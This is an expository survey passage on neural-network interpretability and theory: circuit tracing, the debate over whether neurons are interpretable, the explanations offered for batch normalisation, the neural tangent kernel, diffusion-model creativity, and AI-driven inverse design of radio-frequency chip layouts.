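Tracing circuits by hand takes too long for a whole network, so recent work tries to automate it. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from the neurons that one image excites most. They set a neuron to zero and measure which neurons in the next layer weaken. They keep a connection only if the two neurons also respond strongly to many of the same images, because one neuron can strongly influence another without the two having anything recognisable in common. On a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. It also worked on three other convolutional networks and a transformer.

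*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study transformers, and people annotated about 6,600 features by hand. The early layers again contained curve detectors, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering all angles. Transformers have no built-in preference for local filters, so detecting curves may be useful to any network that learns from photographs.

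That study also scored its circuits for faithfulness, completeness and causality. Faithfulness is

(score from the circuit − score with nothing) / (score from the whole network − score with nothing)

If the whole network gives a category 10 points, an empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 88%. On one transformer, the best method averaged 94% across circuits of different sizes, compared with 30% for random features. Completeness measures how far the score falls when the researchers remove the circuit from the whole network. On the same transformer, the best method reached almost 100%, but random features reached 78%. To measure causality, which concerns the connections between features, the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer. Its features in later layers weakened by about 55% on average, compared with 36% in random circuits. The circuits thus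 reproduced the network's answers very well, but the connections between their features explained much less of what happened inside the network.

A circuit may also depend on which images a researcher happens to use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, found that changing a few examples could change the circuit a program reported. Their remedy is to run the program many times, deleting a random share of the images each time, and to keep only the neurons on which the runs nearly always agree. If each image has a 90% chance of deletion and the required agreement is 95%, their formula gives

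log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.9) = 5.7

which they round down to 5. With high confidence, no five additions, removals or swaps of images will then change the verdict on any of the neurons kept.

In one example, the original circuit for "African crocodile" included a neuron for birds. The stable version dropped it, kept neurons for teeth and was more accurate. On unusual images, stable circuits in the ResNets and a transformer were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 41% fewer neurons. But a stable circuit may still contain a shortcut, because the bird neuron would pass every vote if every crocodile photograph had a bird in it.

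### What counts as a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what a researcher would have to show before calling something a mechanism. They argue that work on convolutional networks has repeated the history of neuroscience, in which researchers found neurons that responded to faces and only later asked what those neurons contributed.

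A researcher must show that the network uses the information. It may be possible to read the hospital's name from a layer's values even if nothing later in the network depends on it. The researcher must also show what a part does, and removing it may not reveal this because the removal may disturb everything downstream. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers. Networks can also compensate for a missing part, so a small effect doesn't prove that the part was unimportant. The researcher then has to explain how the parts work together and check whether the explanation holds for other networks.

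The curve circuit does well by these standards. Its weights show what each part contributes and how the parts combine, a handmade version reproduces the main behaviour, and curve detectors also appear in transformers. Most neuron labels from Network Dissection meet none of the requirements on their own, although GAN Dissection showed by experiment that some units affect the image. Nobody has nearly as complete an account of the features that separate one dog breed from another.

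### The neuron findings of 2026

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the curve circuits, challenged the case for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable and that he and others had misread the evidence. His best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "neuron poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

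Cammarata's explanation is that neurons branch out to related patterns as they learn. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of text.

The essay acknowledges that the figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the definition too loose and thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from an earlier estimate of 1.7% is also partly due to a change of model and method. A fairer comparison uses the older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after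 all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model have one main meaning, which is still a very large increase.

Other researchers have tested the idea on language models in ways that rely less on judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

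Even a small share of a network's neurons may be a large number to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (roughly a word or part of one), but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Shone and Dunlap's Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), examined what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

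This method suits language models because researchers can translate a neuron's contribution into words the model is about to produce. A filter in the middle of InceptionV1 passes its feature map to more filters, so researchers can't readily translate its contribution this way.

Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1 and decided that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common factor. This reading is plausible, and researchers could test it with artificial V shapes that contain no cat or car, as they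 tested the curve detectors with artificial curves.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later networks had adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved versions. If other researchers confirm this, much of the difficulty in interpreting the original came from poor training of its later layers, not from superposition.

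These percentages are not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, because one measure counts neurons that are easy to interpret and the other counts poles with one main job. Neither Tigges's group nor Shone and Dunlap tested a convolutional network. The nearest equivalent is still the 2017 exercise, in which people checked whether labels fitted the image patches that produced a neuron's strongest responses. It did not test whether someone could use a label to predict the neuron's response to a new photograph, as Borowski's participants had to do using pictures.

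## From 2017: building a theory that predicts what training does

Examining a trained network's neurons does not explain why its training methods work, and researchers found many of those methods by trial and error. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said "Machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) also quotes François Chollet, another Google researcher, who thought people were relying on "folklore and magic spells".

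In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove theorems about, although neural networks often worked better. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

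In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were useful and asked only for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. He and LeCun therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun was right that a method can be useful long before anyone understands it. But researchers may also accept a wrong explanation because the method works, as had happened with batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's own examples.

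### A popular explanation that failed its test

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling the values inside a network during training. For each filter, the network takes the values it produces across the current batch of images and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so that training can undo the rescaling where that helps.

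Suppose a filter produces the values 10, 10, 14 and 14. Their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalization turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in the earlier layers turns the original values into 23, 23, 31 and 31, the mean becomes 27 and the standard deviation 4, so the next layer still receives −1, −1, 1 and 1.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing during training, so it has to keep adapting to new inputs. With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, and both the method and the explanation became standard.

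In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by making the inputs to layers unstable again. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after every batch normalisation layer. The noise's average and spread changed at each training step, which made the inputs to later layers even less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it.

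The group also measured the shift more directly. They computed the slopes for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the slopes again. If batch normalisation reduced how much a layer had to adapt to those updates, the two sets of slopes should have been more alike with it than without it, but they were often less alike.

### Smoother slopes, or something else

Santurkar's group proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Each training step relies on the slope staying roughly the same until the step ends. In their measurements, the slope changed far less during a step with batch normalisation, nearly 100 times less early in training, so training could safely take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling the values helped about as much, even though they did not keep the distribution of those values stable.

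Three years later this explanation ran into trouble as well. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness, which is how quickly the slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. A loss with a single weight x shows why sharpness matters. If the loss is ½ax², its sharpness is a and its slope is ax, so a step of size η gives

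new x = (1 − ηa) × old x

With η = 0.1 and a = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and x approaches the minimum at 0. With a = 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and x swings back and forth more widely each time. The boundary is at a = 2/η, which is 20 here.

According to standard theory, steps should be small enough to keep sharpness below that boundary. Cohen's group used the full dataset for every training step and found that sharpness kept rising until it reached about 2/η, then stayed there. The loss jumped up and down from one step to the next but still fell over time. When the researchers reduced the step size, sharpness rose to the new boundary. So the step size largely determined how smooth the loss was where training took place, and the researchers found no evidence that batch normalisation made it smoother. This weakens the smoothing explanation but does not disprove it, because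 most training uses small random batches, with which sharpness does not settle at a fixed value.

The most convincing account of batch normalisation comes from researchers who learned to do without it. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, listed four benefits that earlier work had identified in ResNets, networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input:

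- It keeps each block's contribution small at first, so signals and slopes pass through many layers without growing or vanishing.
- It cancels a bias caused by ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. In a deep network this bias can build up until the untrained network gives every image the same label.
- The random choice of images in each batch adds noise, which acts as regularisation.
- It allows larger steps, which makes training on large batches efficient.

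Brock's group then found a substitute for each benefit of batch normalisation. They scaled down the blocks' contributions, standardised the filters' weights, added other regularisation such as dropout, and limited how far one step could move the weights relative to their size. Their largest network classified 86.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, a record at the time for training without extra data. Engineers now understood batch normalisation well enough to replace it, though this doesn't show which benefit matters most.

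The original explanation is still taught. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalisation as a cure for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the shift and the smoothing as complementary explanations, but calls smoothing the more testable idea. Researchers are still finding new effects. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), subtracting the mean happens to stop weights from drifting towards negative values.

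### What convolution contributes

Convolution builds in assumptions about pictures, unlike batch normalisation, which helps many kinds of network to train. A slight warp rarely changes what a picture shows. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 when stretched a little. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat showed in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012) how layers of filters can produce a description of an image that changes only slightly when the image is warped.

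An older method describes a picture by its frequencies, which are low for broad shading and high for fine stripes. Moving the picture sideways does not change the strength of each frequency, but stretching it by 1% shifts every frequency by about 1%. A frequency of 10 moves by 0.1, while a frequency of 1,000 moves by 10, far enough to be mistaken for a different one. Mallat used wavelets, small wave-shaped filters that each respond to a band of frequencies, with wider bands at higher frequencies. If each band is half as wide as its central frequency, the bands at 10 and 1,000 are 5 and 500 wide. The stretch moves each frequency by 2% of its band's width, so the filters' responses hardly change.

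Mallat's network averages the size of each response over a small area, much as pooling does, and passes the detail lost in averaging to another layer of wavelets. He proved that warping an image changes the final description by at most an amount proportional to the warp's strength. The method did very well on handwritten digits and textures even though its filters are fixed in advance, so some of a convolutional network's ability can come from its structure alone. The theory does not explain what training adds, such as the features that distinguish dog breeds. Its guarantee also may not hold for learned filters, which can amplify tiny changes, as adversarial examples show.

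### Counting what local structure saves

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues have studied why a network needs so few weights to represent a complicated function of an image. If the brightness of each of the 16 pixels in the earlier 4×4 picture is rounded to one of ten levels, a single table that stores a score for every possible picture needs 10¹⁶ entries.

Now suppose the score can be built in stages. Eight functions each combine two neighbouring pixels, four more combine those results in pairs, then two, then one. That makes 15 functions, and each needs a table of only 10 × 10 = 100 entries.

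| How the score is stored | Entries |
|---|---|
| One table for all 16 pixels | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 15 tables, each with two inputs | 1,500 |
| The same, with one shared table per stage | 400 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from combining only a few inputs at a time. Reusing the same table across the picture, as a convolutional layer reuses its filters, reduces the total much less. In *Position* (2025), Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, likewise credit local filters more than shared weights for the success of convolutional networks.

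They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built in this way from a modest number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ weights, but a deep network with connections that match the function's structure needs only about d × ε⁻². With 16 inputs and an error of 0.1, these are again 10¹⁶ and about 1,600. The deep network needs far fewer weights only if the smaller functions have few inputs. A table for a function of nine inputs, as many as a 3×3 filter has on a grey picture, would need a billion entries unless that function could also be broken down.

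Danhofer and colleagues prove that any function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. If there is an efficient procedure for recognising dogs, a compact network for it should exist. This partly fills a gap in the "deep lifts" proof, which assumed that some small network could reproduce the labels. In the McGovern Institute's *Looking into the black box of deep learning networks*, Qianli Liao, who worked with Poggio on the earlier theory, argued that such structure is to be expected because the physical world consists of many local interactions.

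The theorem is too general to explain why training finds the compact network, because it also covers functions that are easy to compute but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, impossible to learn efficiently from examples. Danhofer's group accepts that images must have some further structure that makes them learnable, and that it is still an open question how training exploits that structure. In 2020 Poggio compared the state of deep learning to that of electricity after Volta's battery but before Maxwell's theory.

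### Networks too wide to change

A theory of training has to follow the weights as they change, which is usually too complicated to calculate. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues found an exception in extremely wide networks. Their theory depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = the sum, over all weights, of (slope of the output for x) × (slope of the output for x′)

K measures how much training on one image changes the network's output for another. Suppose a network has two weights, a = 1 and w = 2, and its output is a × ReLU(wx). For a positive input x, the output's slopes with respect to a and w are 2x and x. An input of 1 gives slopes of 2 and 1, and an input of 3 gives 6 and 3, so K = (2 × 6) + (1 × 3) = 15. If the output for 3 is too low by 0.1, one training step of size 0.01 on half the squared error for that input raises the output for 1 by about 0.01 ×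 0.1 × 15 = 0.015.

K normally changes during training because the slopes depend on the weights. But in a sufficiently wide network, each weight needs to move so little that K stays almost constant, even though the many small movements add up to a large change in the output. With K fixed, training follows the same equations as fitting a straight line, which theorists can solve exactly. They can also calculate how well such a network will do on unseen data.

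In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated how accurately infinitely wide convolutional networks would classify CIFAR-10 images. The best reached about 77% accuracy, roughly six percentage points less than an ordinary trained network of the same design without batch normalisation and similar aids. This is impressive for a method that trains no network, and it is more evidence that much of the accuracy comes from the convolutional design.

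The missing six points are hard to recover because the theory excludes feature learning. If the weights hardly move, the filters stay close to their random starting values, and the network never develops detectors for curves or dog heads. Zhao likewise argues that a theorem about this regime may explain why training converges without explaining how a network learns features.

Whether a network learns features depends partly on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to match the output of a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons had to change a lot and gathered around the directions of the three neurons in the smaller one. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, although the error still fell. Theorists call these regimes "rich" and "lazy". They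 have since worked out how to scale very wide networks so that they stay in the rich regime, but the equations for that regime are much harder to solve.

### Predicting individual generated images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, predicted the individual images that trained diffusion models produce, which none of these theories had done.

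In training, a diffusion model receives a photograph with noise added and must estimate the original. The best estimate is an average of all the training images, weighted toward those closest to the noisy image. Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel is 0.6. If the noise typically changes a pixel by 1, the best estimate is 0.52, because the original could easily have been either. If the noise is only 0.1, the best estimate is over 0.9999. As a program removes the noise step by step, the best estimate settles on one training image.

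A diffusion model that learned this perfectly could only reproduce its training data. Real ones make new images, so something must stop them from learning it perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli proposed two properties of convolution:

1. Locality. Each part of the output depends only on a patch of the noisy image, so each part makes its own guess. One corner can settle on a piece of one photograph while another settles on a piece of a different one.
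2. Translation symmetry. The same filters apply everywhere, so the network cannot tell where a patch is. It can therefore use a piece from any position in a training photograph.

The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together where they overlap. If 16 regions could each be filled independently from any of 100 training images, there would be 100¹⁶, or 10³², combinations. Neighbouring patches must match, which rules out most of these combinations, but an enormous number of new images remains. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes each patch as pulled towards a training patch as the noise decreases.

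Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula that calculates the best guess under these two restrictions from the training images, without training a network. They then ran the formula and a trained convolutional network from the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r², the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the formula accounts for.

| Training images | Median r² |
|---|---|
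| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.96 |

This is the strongest example of a theory that explains what these networks do in practice. The formula explains both why the networks do not simply copy their training data and why a particular starting noise leads to a particular picture. Kamb and Ganguli still had to fit one quantity to the trained networks, the patch size, which changes as the noise decreases. They also calculated what the best restricted network would do, but did not show how training produces such a network.

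The fit is worse for networks with attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from distant areas of an image. On CIFAR-10 the median r² falls to about 0.77. A mosaic has no overall plan, so it can give an animal an extra leg as long as each patch looks right. Attention seems to help the parts form a coherent object, but the theory does not yet explain how. Convolution also cannot be the only source of the behaviour. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers and convolutional diffusion models produced nearly identical images from the same noise, so other designs may learn similar preferences from the data.

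GANs have no equivalent theory. A diffusion model's training objective defines a best output for every noisy image, which theorists can calculate, but a GAN's objective does not specify which image should come from which random numbers. Two perfect generators could produce the same faces from completely different random numbers. To predict one picture, a theorist would therefore have to follow the generator and discriminator through all of training, which the GAN stability proofs do not do.

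### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon and 13 colleagues, including Kamb, Cohen and Jacot, argued that such results are early parts of a single theory. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how training moves a network's weights, much as physics describes how forces move objects. The theory would mostly predict overall quantities, such as test error and sharpness, and leave the meaning of neurons to interpretability researchers. The paper gives five lines of evidence and lists open problems in each.

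| Line of evidence | Example | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve | Networks without ReLU learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solvable model of deep networks with nonlinearities |
| Limits of infinite size | The neural tangent kernel | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Test error falls predictably with more data, weights and computing power | A way to calculate how fast it will fall |
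| Settings that theory can explain | The best step size for a small network also suits a much wider one | A full account of why this works at practical sizes |
| Behaviour that different networks share | Different diffusion models turn the same noise into the same image | An agreed way to measure similarity |

The work on training settings is the most persuasive because engineers can use it. Normally the best step size shrinks as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a huge network takes a lot of computing. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and the updates so that the best step size stays nearly constant. An engineer can then find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

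The laws found by experiment are useful too, but they explain less. If ten times as much data cuts the error by 20%, the next tenfold increase should cut it by about another 20%, but nobody can reliably calculate that 20% before running the experiment. The edge of stability is better understood. Later work showed that sharpness stops rising near 2/η because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. Researchers still largely don't know why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

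Simon and colleagues acknowledge that understanding "remains primitive", that theory plays little part in everyday practice, and that training large models is still "more alchemy than science". Eight years after the dispute, a group that includes some of the field's leading theorists still agreed with Rahimi's description. They also shared LeCun's view that the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

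They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that large networks worth studying are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences took decades to mature. This is reasonable, but it would be equally true if there were no unified theory to find. They answer the complaint that solvable networks are far too simple by arguing that theories of small parts can help before anyone has a theory of the whole, as with the step size.

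Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. The paper predicts that human experts will stay involved, and argues that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. The argument about oversight is stronger than the prediction, for which the paper gives little evidence.

The hardest objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and they list describing natural data as an open problem. No one can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. Until theorists can describe what photographs or X-rays have in common, they may be able to predict how quickly a network's error will fall but not whether it will learn to recognise pneumonia or the hospital where the X-ray was taken.

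## From 2022: radio chips whose layouts engineers cannot read

Radio chips depend on the shape of their metal as well as on their transistors. Strips, loops and gaps in the metal filter signals, split them, or pass them efficiently from one part of a circuit to the next. A program can calculate what a given pattern will do to a signal by solving Maxwell's equations, the well-known laws of electric and magnetic fields. Even so, researchers have used convolutional networks to find patterns that work very well that experienced engineers cannot explain.

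An engineer usually starts from a template, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjusts its dimensions until the circuit meets the specification. Inverse design starts from the desired performance and searches for a structure that delivers it. By 2022, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton was using deep learning to design antennas this way, as described in a conference paper cited in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026). With researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the group then extended the method to structures with several connections and to whole amplifiers. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues), published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, describes the results.

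### From a grid of pixels to a chip

The method treats a layer of metal as a black-and-white picture in which each pixel is either metal or empty. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account of the 2024 paper, the grids ranged from 10×10 pixels for a square 200 micrometres wide to 25×25 pixels for one 500 micrometres wide. Each pixel was therefore 20 micrometres across. The process has five steps:

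1. A simulator calculates how each of a large collection of layouts affects a signal.
2. A convolutional network trains on these examples until it can predict the simulator's results from the picture alone. It then serves as a surrogate model, a fast stand-in for the simulator. Karahan's team trained a separate network for each size of grid.
3. A search program makes 4,000 random layouts, and the network predicts how each would behave. The program keeps the ones closest to the target, alters them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeats the process. Engineers call this a genetic algorithm.
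4. Engineers run a full simulation of the best layout, because the network only approximates one.
5. A factory makes the chip, and the engineers measure it.

The network's main output is a set of scattering parameters, which give the strength and timing of the signal that leaves each connection when a signal enters at one of them. Suppose a filter should pass everything at 30 GHz (a strength of 1) and nothing at 60 GHz (a strength of 0). If the network predicts strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 for one layout, the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.1 for another layout give 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. The first layout has the smaller total error, so the search uses altered copies of it in the next round.

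The search program makes layouts by random changes, and the network only scores them. James (2025), in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*, adds that the process takes the transistors' properties into account so that the metal and the rest of the circuit suit each other.

The main gain is speed. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* reports that the method designed a structure 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, while traditional methods would have taken 21 days, roughly 5,000 times as long. That comparison leaves out the time needed to simulate the training data and train the network. The paper says results come within minutes "once trained", as quoted in MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* But engineers can use the same trained network for many designs.

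### What the chips did and what their designers said

Karahan's team had several designs made in a standard industrial process, and the chips performed much as the networks had predicted. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an earlier amplifier from Sengupta's group, in which a pixelated structure connects the transistors to the output. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, a very wide range for one circuit. Its maximum output was between 47 and 89 milliwatts, depending on the frequency, and it converted between 16% and 24.7% of the power it drew into added signal power.

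*Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025), Princeton's announcement of the 2024 paper, quotes Sengupta on the new structures: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." It also warns that the system produces some faulty arrangements and can "hallucinate" elements that don't work, so human designers still have to correct its mistakes. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the designs did not work. Princeton's announcement gives no failure rate, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

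Sengupta returned to the subject in *IEEE Spectrum*, whose July 2026 issue covered the "dark art" of radio-chip design, according to IEEE's *radio chip Archives* (2026). Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta's description of some chips as "more like modern art than circuit layouts" and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. AlphaGo's move 37 had similarly puzzled professional Go players, but engineers can measure how well a chip performs.

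By 2025, networks were doing more of the design. *Dall-EM* (2025) presented a diffusion model that turns the desired scattering parameters into a layout in seconds. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) added a program that learns by trial and error to choose the circuit, after which inverse design supplies the metal structures. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a project led by Sengupta to automate such work.

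### Layouts that only look good to the network

A surrogate model's errors do more damage in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search favours layouts that the network overrates. Suppose all 4,000 layouts in a round are equally good, and the network's errors are random and follow a bell curve centred on zero. The layout that looks best is then the one the network overrates most, on average by about 3.6 standard deviations. An attacker exploits a classifier's errors in a similar way by looking for images that it gets wrong.

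Radio structures are especially prone to this because a tiny change can have a large effect. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding one metal pixel substantially changed how much signal passed through. A network that interpolates smoothly between its training examples can easily miss such a jump. The search may then settle on a layout that fails in the full simulation.

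Liang, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design*, found this problem in circuit boards. Some layouts that their surrogate rated highly had large errors in the simulator. Steering a diffusion model with the surrogate gave almost no improvement over the unguided model. The group then used the surrogate only to suggest a direction for each change, and used the simulator to choose among a few candidates. The simulated results were up to 21.2% closer to the target than those of the unguided model.

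These failures are a practical reason to want an explanation. An engineer who understands how a coil works has some idea what to adjust when a measurement is wrong, but may have to run the search again if the layout is pixelated.

### A filter with a hidden path

A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with British colleagues, tried to see how one of these designs works by measuring the electric field just above it. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) studies a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The group built the filter on a circuit board rather than a chip, with pixels 0.9 millimetres wide.

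The layout was a grid of 13×13 pixels. With two choices for each pixel, the number of possible layouts is

2¹⁶⁹ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁵⁰

The group simulated 100,000 of these and expanded the set to 400,000 by rotating and mirroring them. They used 90% for training and 10% for validation. The training set therefore covered less than one in 10⁴⁵ of the possible layouts. The network took a picture of a layout and predicted the real and imaginary parts of three scattering parameters at 19 frequencies, 114 numbers in all. Its mean error on the validation layouts was 3.2%.

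That is impressive, but the test may have been easier than it sounds. The paper doesn't report whether the rotated and mirrored versions of a layout were kept together in either the training or the validation set. If they weren't, the network could have done well on some validation layouts by matching them to near-copies in its training data. The finished filter is better evidence, because a genetic algorithm guided by the network designed it and its measured behaviour agreed closely with the simulation. The filter passed more than 92% of the signal's power at frequencies up to 7 GHz and less than 1% above 9.5 GHz.

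To map the field, the group moved a small glass probe across the filter in steps of half a pixel. The probe contains a crystal that changes the polarisation of light according to the strength of the electric field, so it can measure the field while disturbing it very little.

The map showed a continuous path from input to output at the frequencies the filter lets through. The path is hard to spot in the layout because some of its pixels touch only at their corners. The field around the path resembled that of a transmission line, a strip of metal that carries signals across a circuit. A one-pixel gap surrounds the path, with unconnected metal on the far side. Zhou and colleagues think this metal interacts with the path across the gap and slows the wave, which would make the filter behave as if it were larger.

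At 8.2 GHz, where half the power got through, the field formed standing waves, with fixed peaks and troughs. This behaviour resembles that of a conventional filter made from neighbouring lines, with diagonal pieces of metal acting as stubs, the short side branches that block chosen frequencies. At 10 GHz the standing waves were stronger and closer to the input, so little power reached the output.

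These measurements explain a good deal about the kind of device the search had found, which used familiar physics in an unfamiliar shape, but less about its particular layout. Zhou and colleagues write only that its behaviour and that of conventional filters "somewhat correspond". An engineer can't tell from the map why the filter starts to block signals above 7 GHz rather than 6, or which pixels to move to change that. The group also inferred the unconnected metal's role from the field pattern. Removing that metal and measuring again would be a more direct test, as swapping the side markers was for the COVID-19 detectors. A low-pass filter also has a much simpler job than the output structure of a wideband amplifier.

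### The same strangeness without a network

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design layouts that look just as strange, but without a neural network. *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks* describes their program, which starts from a simple pattern. At each step, it makes between four and twelve altered versions, each with up to ten pixels flipped at random, and simulates them all in full at the same time. It keeps the best version if it is better than the current layout, and otherwise discards the changes. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a small group of layouts towards the best ones found so far, can first supply a good starting point.

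Their designs use three layers of metal, joined in places by vertical connections called vias. A via is possible only where there is metal directly above and below it. At each position on the grid, there are five ways to arrange the metal that leave no room for a via, two that leave room for one, and one that leaves room for two. Each possible via can be present or absent, so the number of options per position is

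5 + (2 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 13

On a grid the size of the Chalmers filter, this would allow 13¹⁶⁹ layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) gives a figure of 10³²⁴ for a single component in one of the USC designs.

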